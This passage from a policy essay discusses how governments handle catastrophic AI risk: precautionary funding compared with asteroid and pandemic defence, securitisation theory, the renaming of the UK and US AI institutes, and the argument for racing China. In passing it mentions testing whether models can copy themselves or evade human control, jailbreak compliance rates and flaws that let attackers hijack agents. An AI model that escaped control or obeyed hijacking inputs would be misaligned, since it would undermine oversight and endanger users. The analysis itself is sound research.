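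Wiener thinks the strongest reason to act in advance is that people can't learn from such disasters, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. This matters for AI because smaller failures may come first. Developers and officials could learn from the Hugging Face attack, which did little harm. If many such incidents precede a catastrophe, and people act on the warnings, AI is less of an "uncommons" problem than an asteroid is. Wiener also cautions that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. People who fear that slowing AI development would let China take the lead are making this kind of argument.

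### When governments do pay early

Governments sometimes impose large costs on voters for a distant benefit. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, studied this through a century of pension policy in four countries. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, sets out the conditions Jacobs identified. Politicians need some safety from electoral defeat. Political elites need to agree broadly that the policy will work. Well-organised groups that would bear the cost need to find the investment attractive compared with their other options.

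The last condition can outweigh the others, as Jacobs (2008) found in *The Politics of When* by comparing Britain with the United States. Margaret Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority in a centralised system, which should have made it easier to impose early costs. But her 1986 reform mostly cut benefits for future pensioners, which delayed the losses. Power was much more dispersed in the United States, yet in 1977 Congress and President Carter enacted the country's largest peacetime tax increase to date to build up a surplus for future pensions. A second reform in 1983 cost more than half a percent of GDP a year through 1989.

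Jacobs argues that organised groups look further ahead than most voters, but would rather push a long-term problem onto somebody else than pay to solve it. They accept an investment when political institutions prevent them from doing so.

AI policy meets these conditions poorly. Experts disagree about the size of the danger, whereas pension planners can count the people who will retire in thirty years. AI companies are well organised and know more about the technology than most legislators, but they can also shift the burden to others, either by supporting rules that mainly restrict their rivals or by opposing any rule and leaving the public to bear most of the damage if something goes wrong. On Jacobs's account, safety rules would be more likely to be adopted if companies expected some costly rule to pass anyway and could argue only about its design.

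### Why asteroids get money

Planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that could hit the Earth, is a hard case for this account. Asteroids at least 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, hit the Earth about once every 20,000 years. The United States covers only about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so most of the area a US programme protects is foreign territory or open ocean. Voters receive no direct payment, and a successful programme may have nothing to deflect for centuries.

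The US government funds planetary defense even though dangerous asteroid impacts are rare. NASA's annual budget for it rose from about $4 million around 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened the time it takes to orbit a larger asteroid by roughly half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million.

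Vivid events probably helped asteroid defense win funding. Telescopes recorded fragments of a comet hitting Jupiter in 1994, two Hollywood films about impacts came out in 1998, and a meteor over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk injured more than 1,000 people in 2013. But vividness seems to be only part of the explanation, since there have been films about AI too, and pandemics have left far worse memories than asteroids.

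Almost every argument for preparing is stronger for pandemics than for asteroids. The 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people, and Covid killed more than a million Americans. The United States spends far more on pandemics, but the money comes in bursts, and officials often let the protection lapse. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress provided most of it. The government then distributed tens of millions of protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them before Covid. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness programme of about $65 billion over seven to ten years, which Congress never fully funded. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest during Covid.

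One difference is cost. In the invented example, a defence that halved threat B would save a self-interested government about 0.2 units over a term. If the defence cost 0.05 units, the government would gain by paying for all of it, even though most of the benefit went to foreigners. Asteroid surveys are cheap enough for one rich country to justify paying for them alone on this basis. Biden's pandemic programme would have cost roughly 40 to 60 times as much a year as NASA's planetary defence. Much of pandemic preparedness also needs constant renewal, because masks and medicines expire.

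The risk from asteroids is also unusually easy to measure. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead and publicly revise the odds of an impact. In February 2025 they put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, and within days new observations brought it close to zero. A survey of asteroids can also approach completion, since one with a known, safe orbit needs little further attention, whereas new viruses keep evolving.

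Perhaps most important, hardly anyone loses from planetary defence. It imposes no rules on an industry or on people's private lives, and it gives scientists and aerospace companies work they want. Vaccination, limits on risky laboratory research and school closures all have determined opponents. The comparison can't show how much each difference matters, since planetary defence has all these advantages at once. A lack of opponents does not seem to be enough, however. No industry opposes action on supervolcanoes either, but nobody knows how to stop an eruption, and governments do little beyond monitoring.

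By these standards, AI catastrophe looks more like a pandemic than an asteroid strike. Its probability is in dispute, the danger changes with every generation of models, and some of the proposed remedies would slow a very large industry. The comparison also suggests that governments will find research and voluntary testing the easiest AI policies to adopt, because they are cheap and threaten few people's interests. Both will probably get money long before binding limits on developers become law.

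### Risk registers and a catastrophe law

Governments have tried to correct this neglect by making officials list dangers that nobody is currently asking about. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, they looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for deliberate attacks. Threat B would have a 9.6 percent chance of happening within five years, so it would probably stay on such a list, but a danger that was small now and growing quickly would be less likely to.

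Listing a risk on the UK's risk register does not ensure good preparation. Pandemic influenza was among the highest-ranked risks for years before Covid, but the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and relied too much on plans for influenza.

The 2023 register had no worst-case scenario for loss of control of AI. It treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a pressure that builds up over time. Its short passage on AI mentioned disinformation, a present harm, and a possible loss of economic competitiveness, but not catastrophe. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 26 long-term pressures, which gave AI more space. That format suits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, which grow out of smaller harms. It suits a sudden loss of control less well, because officials would have to respond to that as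 an emergency.

The US Congress attached the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to its 2022 defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency FEMA to assess dangers to human civilisation over the next 30 years. These include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. Officials must also plan how to keep civilians supplied with basic needs after a catastrophe, which is closer to relief than to prevention.

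RAND, a policy research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It included a chapter on AI alongside the older dangers. RAND concluded that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, destabilise governments and infrastructure, and perhaps leave people without control over their future, but it stressed how uncertain all of this was. The assessment gave the danger official recognition but placed no requirements on AI developers. After the first report, the Act requires a new one only every ten years, which is a very long interval for AI, though reasonable for volcanoes.

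The 2022 Act sets no target for AI comparable to the one Congress set for asteroids in a 2005 law, which told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, but Congress could judge the agency against the target, and astronomers could use it to argue for a larger budget.

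## Treating AI as a security matter: whose survival is at stake

Governments that have neglected a danger for years can act quickly once they see it as a matter of survival. They find money without the usual arguments over cost, work in secret, and ask people to accept restrictions that would normally cause an outcry. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore want governments to treat it as a security threat. But most governments take security to mean the safety of their own country, and a country can protect itself from a rival in ways that make a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

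### How a danger becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They held that a danger becomes a security matter only when a speaker with some authority claims that it threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts this as grounds for exceptional measures.

Suppose a prime minister calls a drought a threat to the nation's survival and asks parliament to put the army in charge of the reservoirs. She is the speaker, the nation is what she wants to protect, parliament is the audience, and military control of the water is the exceptional measure. Her speech is only an attempt, which scholars call a securitising move. If parliament rejects her claim, the water companies continue to handle the drought.

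*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, describes the audience as one of the least developed concepts in the theory's original version. Buzan and his colleagues wrote that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but their criteria for acceptance were vague. An issue may also have several audiences. Tony Blair did not win the British public's support for invading Iraq in 2003, yet Parliament voted for the invasion. One scholar suggested treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so researchers would still have to decide how large a change counts.

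AI policy has the same difficulty. Max gives the example of American officials who present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European companies that have had good experiences with Chinese technology may not accept the claim, however often those officials repeat it.

Securitisation is narrower than framing. To securitise an issue, someone must claim that survival is at stake, ask for exceptional powers and convince others. A frame requires none of these. For example, the view that data centres should pay for their own electricity is a frame.

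Ordinary risk regulation differs from both. In *Securitisation and riskification*, Corry separates security politics, which deals with the direct cause of a harm, from risk politics, which deals with the conditions that make the harm possible. A government acts against a direct cause when it stops a hostile state from stealing a particular model. When it requires every developer to test models and report accidents, it changes the conditions in which accidents happen, a task with no enemy to defeat and no obvious end.

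People can talk about survival and still choose risk regulation. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* describes this pattern in climate policy, where talk of crisis and even apocalypse rarely leads to exceptional measures and mostly accompanies piecemeal, technical ones. American AI policy in late 2026 looked similar. Outside auditors and approval before release resemble how governments regulate banks and medicines. On a strict reading of the theory, people who warned of an AI catastrophe had made many securitising moves but had not yet securitised the issue.

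Some scholars reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and study routine practices as well as speeches. On this view, an official who decides which models to test, and for what, can help make AI a security matter without any emergency law.

### The nation or humanity

Warnings about strategic loss fit the theory easily. The speaker is usually a politician or official who wants to protect the nation from a rival state, and the audience is often a legislature that already believes such states are dangerous. The exceptional measures might include secrecy, export bans, or permission for companies to build power stations without the usual reviews.

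People who warn of catastrophic risk want to protect humanity as a whole. No parliament can accept their claim on humanity's behalf, so they have to convince several governments, above all those of the United States and China, because either could continue developing AI if the other stopped. The measures they propose, such as limits on training or foreign inspectors in data centres, would also restrict the governments they are trying to persuade.

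Scholars call securitisation "macrosecuritisation" when the thing to be protected is larger than a single state. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about how China has positioned itself in global security debates, gives humanity, civilisation and nature as examples. The Cold War partly fits this definition, since each side claimed to defend a way of life that many countries shared.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why states so often fail to protect humanity as a whole. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that the great powers decide what happens because no world body has the authority to act for humanity. Their leaders hear the same danger described both as a threat to humanity, which calls for states to restrain themselves together, and as a threat to the nation, which calls for more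 power than its rivals have. If leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, they put the nation first.

Sears named three conditions that affect which account wins: how stable the balance of power between states is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. In the United States of late 2026, the balance of power and leaders' beliefs clearly favoured the national account. Chinese companies had almost caught up, and Trump believed that whoever wins AI wins. The influence of domestic groups was more mixed, because the heads of some leading AI companies had asked for a slower pace.

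### The nuclear talks of 1946

One of Sears's three case studies is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make material for bombs. No country would be allowed to have such a plant of its own, so inspectors would not have to guess what a national plant was for.

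Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added the conditions that no state could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the details of inspection later.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. Both governments could say they wanted to abolish the bomb, but neither would accept being the weaker side during the transition. A UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.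 The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### How far the parallel goes

Some scholars doubt that rivalry explains such failures. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, puts more weight on disagreement about the danger itself. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by the same author, states that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Leaders who do not believe that humanity is in danger are not choosing their nation over humanity. By the time most people recognised the threat, so much depended on nuclear weapons that getting rid of them had become difficult.

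*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) looks at how people think about time. Campaigners against nuclear weapons told governments that humanity's time might be running out, while governments treated the weapons as something humanity could live with indefinitely.

These explanations have different consequences for AI. If Sears is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would probably help most. If leaders instead fail to act because they don't believe in the danger, evidence about how AI systems behave would matter more, and would need to arrive before whole economies depend on those systems.

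Sears's choice of successes is also open to dispute. He counted biological weapons among the threats on which the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questioned this because the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggested that international control of missile defences was an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defences in 1972, during the Cold War. Each could save money and avoid a new round of arms building if the other held back too, so neither needed to put humanity first.

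Another problem with the theory is that agreement among the great powers does little to explain success, because it is very close to what Sears means by success. His three conditions are more useful, but only if researchers can measure them before they know how a case turned out. One of the three cases he studied in detail, AI, is still unfinished.

AI also differs from the bomb in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. In 1946 the American government owned the only atomic bombs, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they could do. By contrast, private companies build most advanced AI, and experts disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe at all. Inspectors can find a large data centre much as they could find a uranium plant, but a thief can carry a finished model away on a few disks.

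Even a leader who cares only about their own nation has more reason to be cautious with AI than with bombs. A bomb does not choose its own target, so a government could hope that its bombs would threaten only its enemies. But if a government loses control of an AI system, its own people may be among the first victims.

The article on lock-in gives a reason this may not be enough. Its author borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company or government that cares mostly about the near future may always find one more rung worth the risk.

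### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. By June 2025 both had removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

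| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, or missing from the announcement | Bias and freedom of speech | Ways to authenticate AI-generated content |
| Kept | Tests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for chemical, biological and cyber dangers |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists | Assessments of rival countries' models and of international competition; resistance to foreign rules that burden American companies |
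| Examples of tests since then | Weapons and hacking skills, the strength of safeguards, persuasion, and whether models can copy themselves | Security, ability and political slant of Chinese models; flaws that let attackers take over AI agents |

The British changes kept some present harms among the institute's concerns. The government named fraud and child sexual abuse but left out bias. A security body is likely to find fraud easier to deal with because a criminal is behind it, whereas a biased model may harm people without anyone intending it. Officials find a hostile state easier to focus on than a software fault for the same reason.

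The official description of whom the British institute was meant to protect also changed. Its founding mission in 2023 was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Kyle instead talked about protecting British citizens and those of allies. But he also said that the institute's work would not change, and this seems to have been broadly true for loss of control. The institute kept staff on the problem and went on testing for abilities that could help a model escape control, such as copying itself to other computers. In July 2025, under its new name, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

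In the United States, loss of control became less prominent. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the old institute helped to carry out, had listed a model's ability to evade human control as a danger of advanced AI, whichever country the model came from. Lutnick's announcement named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. Part of the older concern returned a month later, when Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in a research programme on AI control.

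One of CAISI's main publications after the change was a September 2025 comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The results are useful to anyone choosing a model, and they are also an argument for buying American ones.

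Neither change securitised AI in the strict sense, because neither government gained exceptional powers and companies still submitted their models voluntarily. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so the American renaming was partly a move away from security claims. Both countries had also changed governments since founding their institutes, which may explain the new names better than any theory of security. The names themselves reveal little. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) found that American, European and Chinese policy texts use words such as "safety" for quite different things.

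### Presenting a catastrophe as a national threat

People who worry about catastrophic risk have practical reasons to describe it as a threat to national security. Officials with security clearances can check a model's answers against classified information about weapons, which most outside researchers cannot see. Defence laboratories and intelligence agencies also employ specialists whom a new regulator would struggle to hire. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker control the computer it was using. OpenAI then fixed them.

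Security claims also appeal to both American parties, as the reaction to the Megaspeed affair showed. Such claims may have helped the American institute survive. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and an office known mainly for work on bias would have been an easy target. Tests for biological weapons gave the new administration a reason to keep the institute, though nobody can say what would have happened without them.

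Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that efforts to protect humanity succeed only if states see them as part of their own national interest. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also destroy the nation, so a government that cares about national survival already has a reason to prevent it.

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warned that applying a national security frame could make threats to humanity worse, and proposed a separate kind of security policy to protect humankind. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, criticised this proposal for taking too positive a view of security. Belfield thought securitisation might be necessary to motivate governments, but feared they could use it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

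In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more specific objection that military aims have already begun to weaken safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their argument starts with how engineers decide that a machine is safe enough, which is by estimating its risks and comparing them with a threshold that society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, suggested that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people normally accept. He believed that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

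No such threshold exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, and have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify rapid military adoption. Suppose an army would reject ordinary targeting software that mistook a bus for a tank once in a thousand cases, but accepts an AI system that does so once in fifty because officials think China will soon have one. Fear of a rival has then lowered the threshold. This may also weaken the army, since an enemy can exploit an unreliable system. Military standards can then influence civilian ones.

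They add that AI safety researchers have adopted engineering terms without the strict requirements behind them. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Such a case is hard to make for a general-purpose model when nobody has specified what the model will be used for.

Their own example shows that rivalry between states does not make low standards inevitable. Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and he believed Truman was right to use the bomb. Much depends on whether elected institutions or the people who build the technology set the threshold.

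Khlaaf and Myers West also treat fear of an arms race and fear of extinction as if both led to the same policy. Many people who fear loss of control want developers to slow down, which would give engineers more time to meet a strict standard. Their objection applies better to people who hold both fears, as Amodei does, because a wish to stay ahead of China can override a wish for caution. Their description of existential risks as speculative was easier to defend in 2025 than after the Hugging Face attack. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe from that attack, so Starr's method cannot yet produce a threshold for catastrophic risk.

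CAISI's duties strengthen the objection. The same office tests American models and represents American companies' interests against foreign regulation, so an official who finds a serious fault in a leading American model may have a reason to keep quiet about it. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the two jobs to different offices and requiring the testers to publish results for American models as well as Chinese ones.

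## The argument that losing the race is the greater danger

Many people who want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but think losing to China would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to build it. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

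*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei now holds that view while calling for a slower pace, so a person can accept much of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The state that leads in AI will gain a decisive or lasting advantage over the others.
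2. China is racing for that advantage.
3. If the United States held back, China would not do the same, or nobody could check whether it had.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe that comes with speed.

If all four are true, the United States should put speed first. The argument also depends on very powerful AI arriving fairly soon, since there would be little reason to hurry now if it were several decades away.

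### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. Being better armed than everyone else is not enough, as the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and still could not make the Soviet Union accept its plan for controlling them.

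The case for such a lead in AI usually depends on AI systems that improve AI. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If both countries progress at a steady pace, the gap stays at six months. But if American systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, and fit ten years of ordinary progress into the next six months, China will be ten years behind by the time its systems reach the same point. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI development may already be an early stage of this process. They also describe some analysts' fears that a country with such a lead could, for example, find an enemy's hidden submarines and missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

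One objection is that leads in AI have so far been short. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods private. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and four months later China's DeepSeek released a similar model. Companies can also catch up by training a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

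Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends partly on the same machines, so a lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models. An AI company could also protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own research, so that rivals couldn't copy the model's answers.

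Rivals could still steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level could withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get them to level 4.

It is also unclear how large a lead a country would need to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Armies also need large numbers of physical weapons, such as drones, and a better model does not immediately increase the supply.

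Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons in a first strike it could not realistically rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its systems from any network. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at guessing how humans might defeat them.

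AI that improves itself very quickly is therefore the best reason to expect a decisive advantage. But it would also leave people the least time to check whether they could control what they had built. If they lost control, no state would have the advantage. Anyone who defends the first premise by predicting such rapid improvement must also accept a higher risk of catastrophe, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

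Other people expect AI's benefits to go to whichever country uses it most widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that a group of new Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. It argues that when good models are cheap and plentiful, a country gains more from using them well throughout its economy than from owning the best ones. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, similarly defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

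A lead in adoption could last, since a country that builds its hospitals and factories around one supplier's systems may find it expensive to switch. But several countries can benefit from adoption at once, and a country that starts a year late may lose some sales but keep its independence. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead of this kind is worth having, as in any other competitive industry, but governments don't usually abandon safety rules to stay ahead in medicines or cars.

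Even a false belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous. A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either nuclear power would go to war over research that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

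### Is China racing for the same prize?

China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, quote the goal of building "China's first-mover advantage". But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

Recent Chinese plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI across industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and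 electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an end point than the English term does.

Spending also looks different in the two countries. A state that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably concentrate its scarce advanced chips in a few very large projects. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do this. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that openly want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion up to and including its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Governments tend to restrict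 experts' travel when they think those experts know something valuable.

The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. However, a narrow gap doesn't show what China is aiming for. Copying a leader is usually cheaper than overtaking one, so a country that only wanted good, cheap models for its factories might also end up just behind the United States.

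Much of the published case that China is not racing to AGI comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote a paper with the person who wrote the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. These writers also have to judge from public evidence. A government with a secret AGI programme would not describe it in a Five-Year Plan, although it would struggle to hide the data centres.

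According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the commission that recommended a new Manhattan Project had little evidence that China was running one. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

China is clearly competing to adopt AI widely and to sell it abroad, but there is much less evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. This is a problem for the argument because superintelligence might be valuable enough to justify great risks, whereas coming second in adoption would not cost the United States its freedom. People who defend the argument sometimes use evidence about adoption to show that there is a race, and fears about superintelligence to show how much is at stake.

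A cautious official could reply that China's present intentions matter less than what it could do. Its companies have capable engineers and nearly equal models, and Beijing could decide next year to put the country's chips under central control. That is a good reason to watch for such a decision, but a weaker reason to act as if Beijing had already made it.

### Would American restraint go unmatched?

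The claim that restraint would only help China resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two players each have a reason to betray the other, although both would do better if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the dilemma to reconstruct the argument for racing, then change the values assigned to the outcomes to reflect their objections. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the two states. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes.

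| Outcome for one state | Argument for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in the first column, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Adding the dangers of a race makes this result worse for both but doesn't change what either should do.

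Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a state now gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. But with these payoffs, racing is still the better choice for a state that sees even a small chance of its rival racing, because it would get 1 instead of 0 if the rival races and lose nothing if the rival holds back.

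Either of two changes would reverse this. Racing alone might be worse than mutual restraint, because a state can lose control of its own AI even when its rival isn't racing. If racing alone were worth 2, a state would do better to hold back unless it thought its rival was more likely than not to race. Alternatively, a race between both states might be so dangerous that losing would be better, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote. A state that believed this should hold back even if its rival did not.

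Their main answer is that the two countries' decisions affect each other, whereas the table treats China's choice as fixed. Chinese leaders watch what the United States does and are less likely to race if they don't expect it to dominate them. The United States can also offer China something in return for restraint, such as a share in the benefits of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they don't think anyone can be certain of that.

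Even a rival willing to accept limits might cheat. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is unusually hard to apply to AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical. To find out what a model is for, an inspector might have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, such as running it on distinct hardware. These standards might help prevent war, but they would not limit a dangerous civilian model.

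In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman favour international safety standards with verification and controls on computing power. Inspectors could find today's large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues warn that this may not be enough for long, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. If they are right, verification will get harder with time, and a government that waits until it trusts its rival may find little left to inspect.

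Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have proposed an arrangement in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that tries to build superintelligence. This would require less trust because a state would not have to believe its rival's promises, though it would have to notice the project in time. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a project, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

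Some forms of restraint may make sense even if a rival doesn't match them. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would slow China down too, so it shouldn't be counted simply as a loss of speed, as every safety measure is in the argument for racing. Abiri goes further and claims that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, so it offers limited support for that claim about AI. A week of extra tests before release might cause very little delay, unlike a long pause in training, which would certainly slow development.

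### Is a rival's victory worse than the added risk?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", a precedent for the claim that speed is worth the risk. They worry that officials who cannot accept losing might tolerate a more than 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has already said that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than using systems whose goals do not fully match ours.

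In a hypothetical example of this trade, if the United States develops AI carefully, there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 40 percent chance that its rival wins. If it races, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10 percent and the chance that its rival wins falls to 20 percent.

Suppose that racing, compared with proceeding carefully, raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10% and lowers the chance that the rival wins from 40% to 20%. Racing then adds 5 percentage points to one risk and takes 20 off the other, so it has the lower expected loss only if the rival's win would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe.

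| How the rival behaves | Added chance of catastrophe | Cut in the rival's chance of winning | Racing pays only if the rival's win is |
|---|---|---|---|
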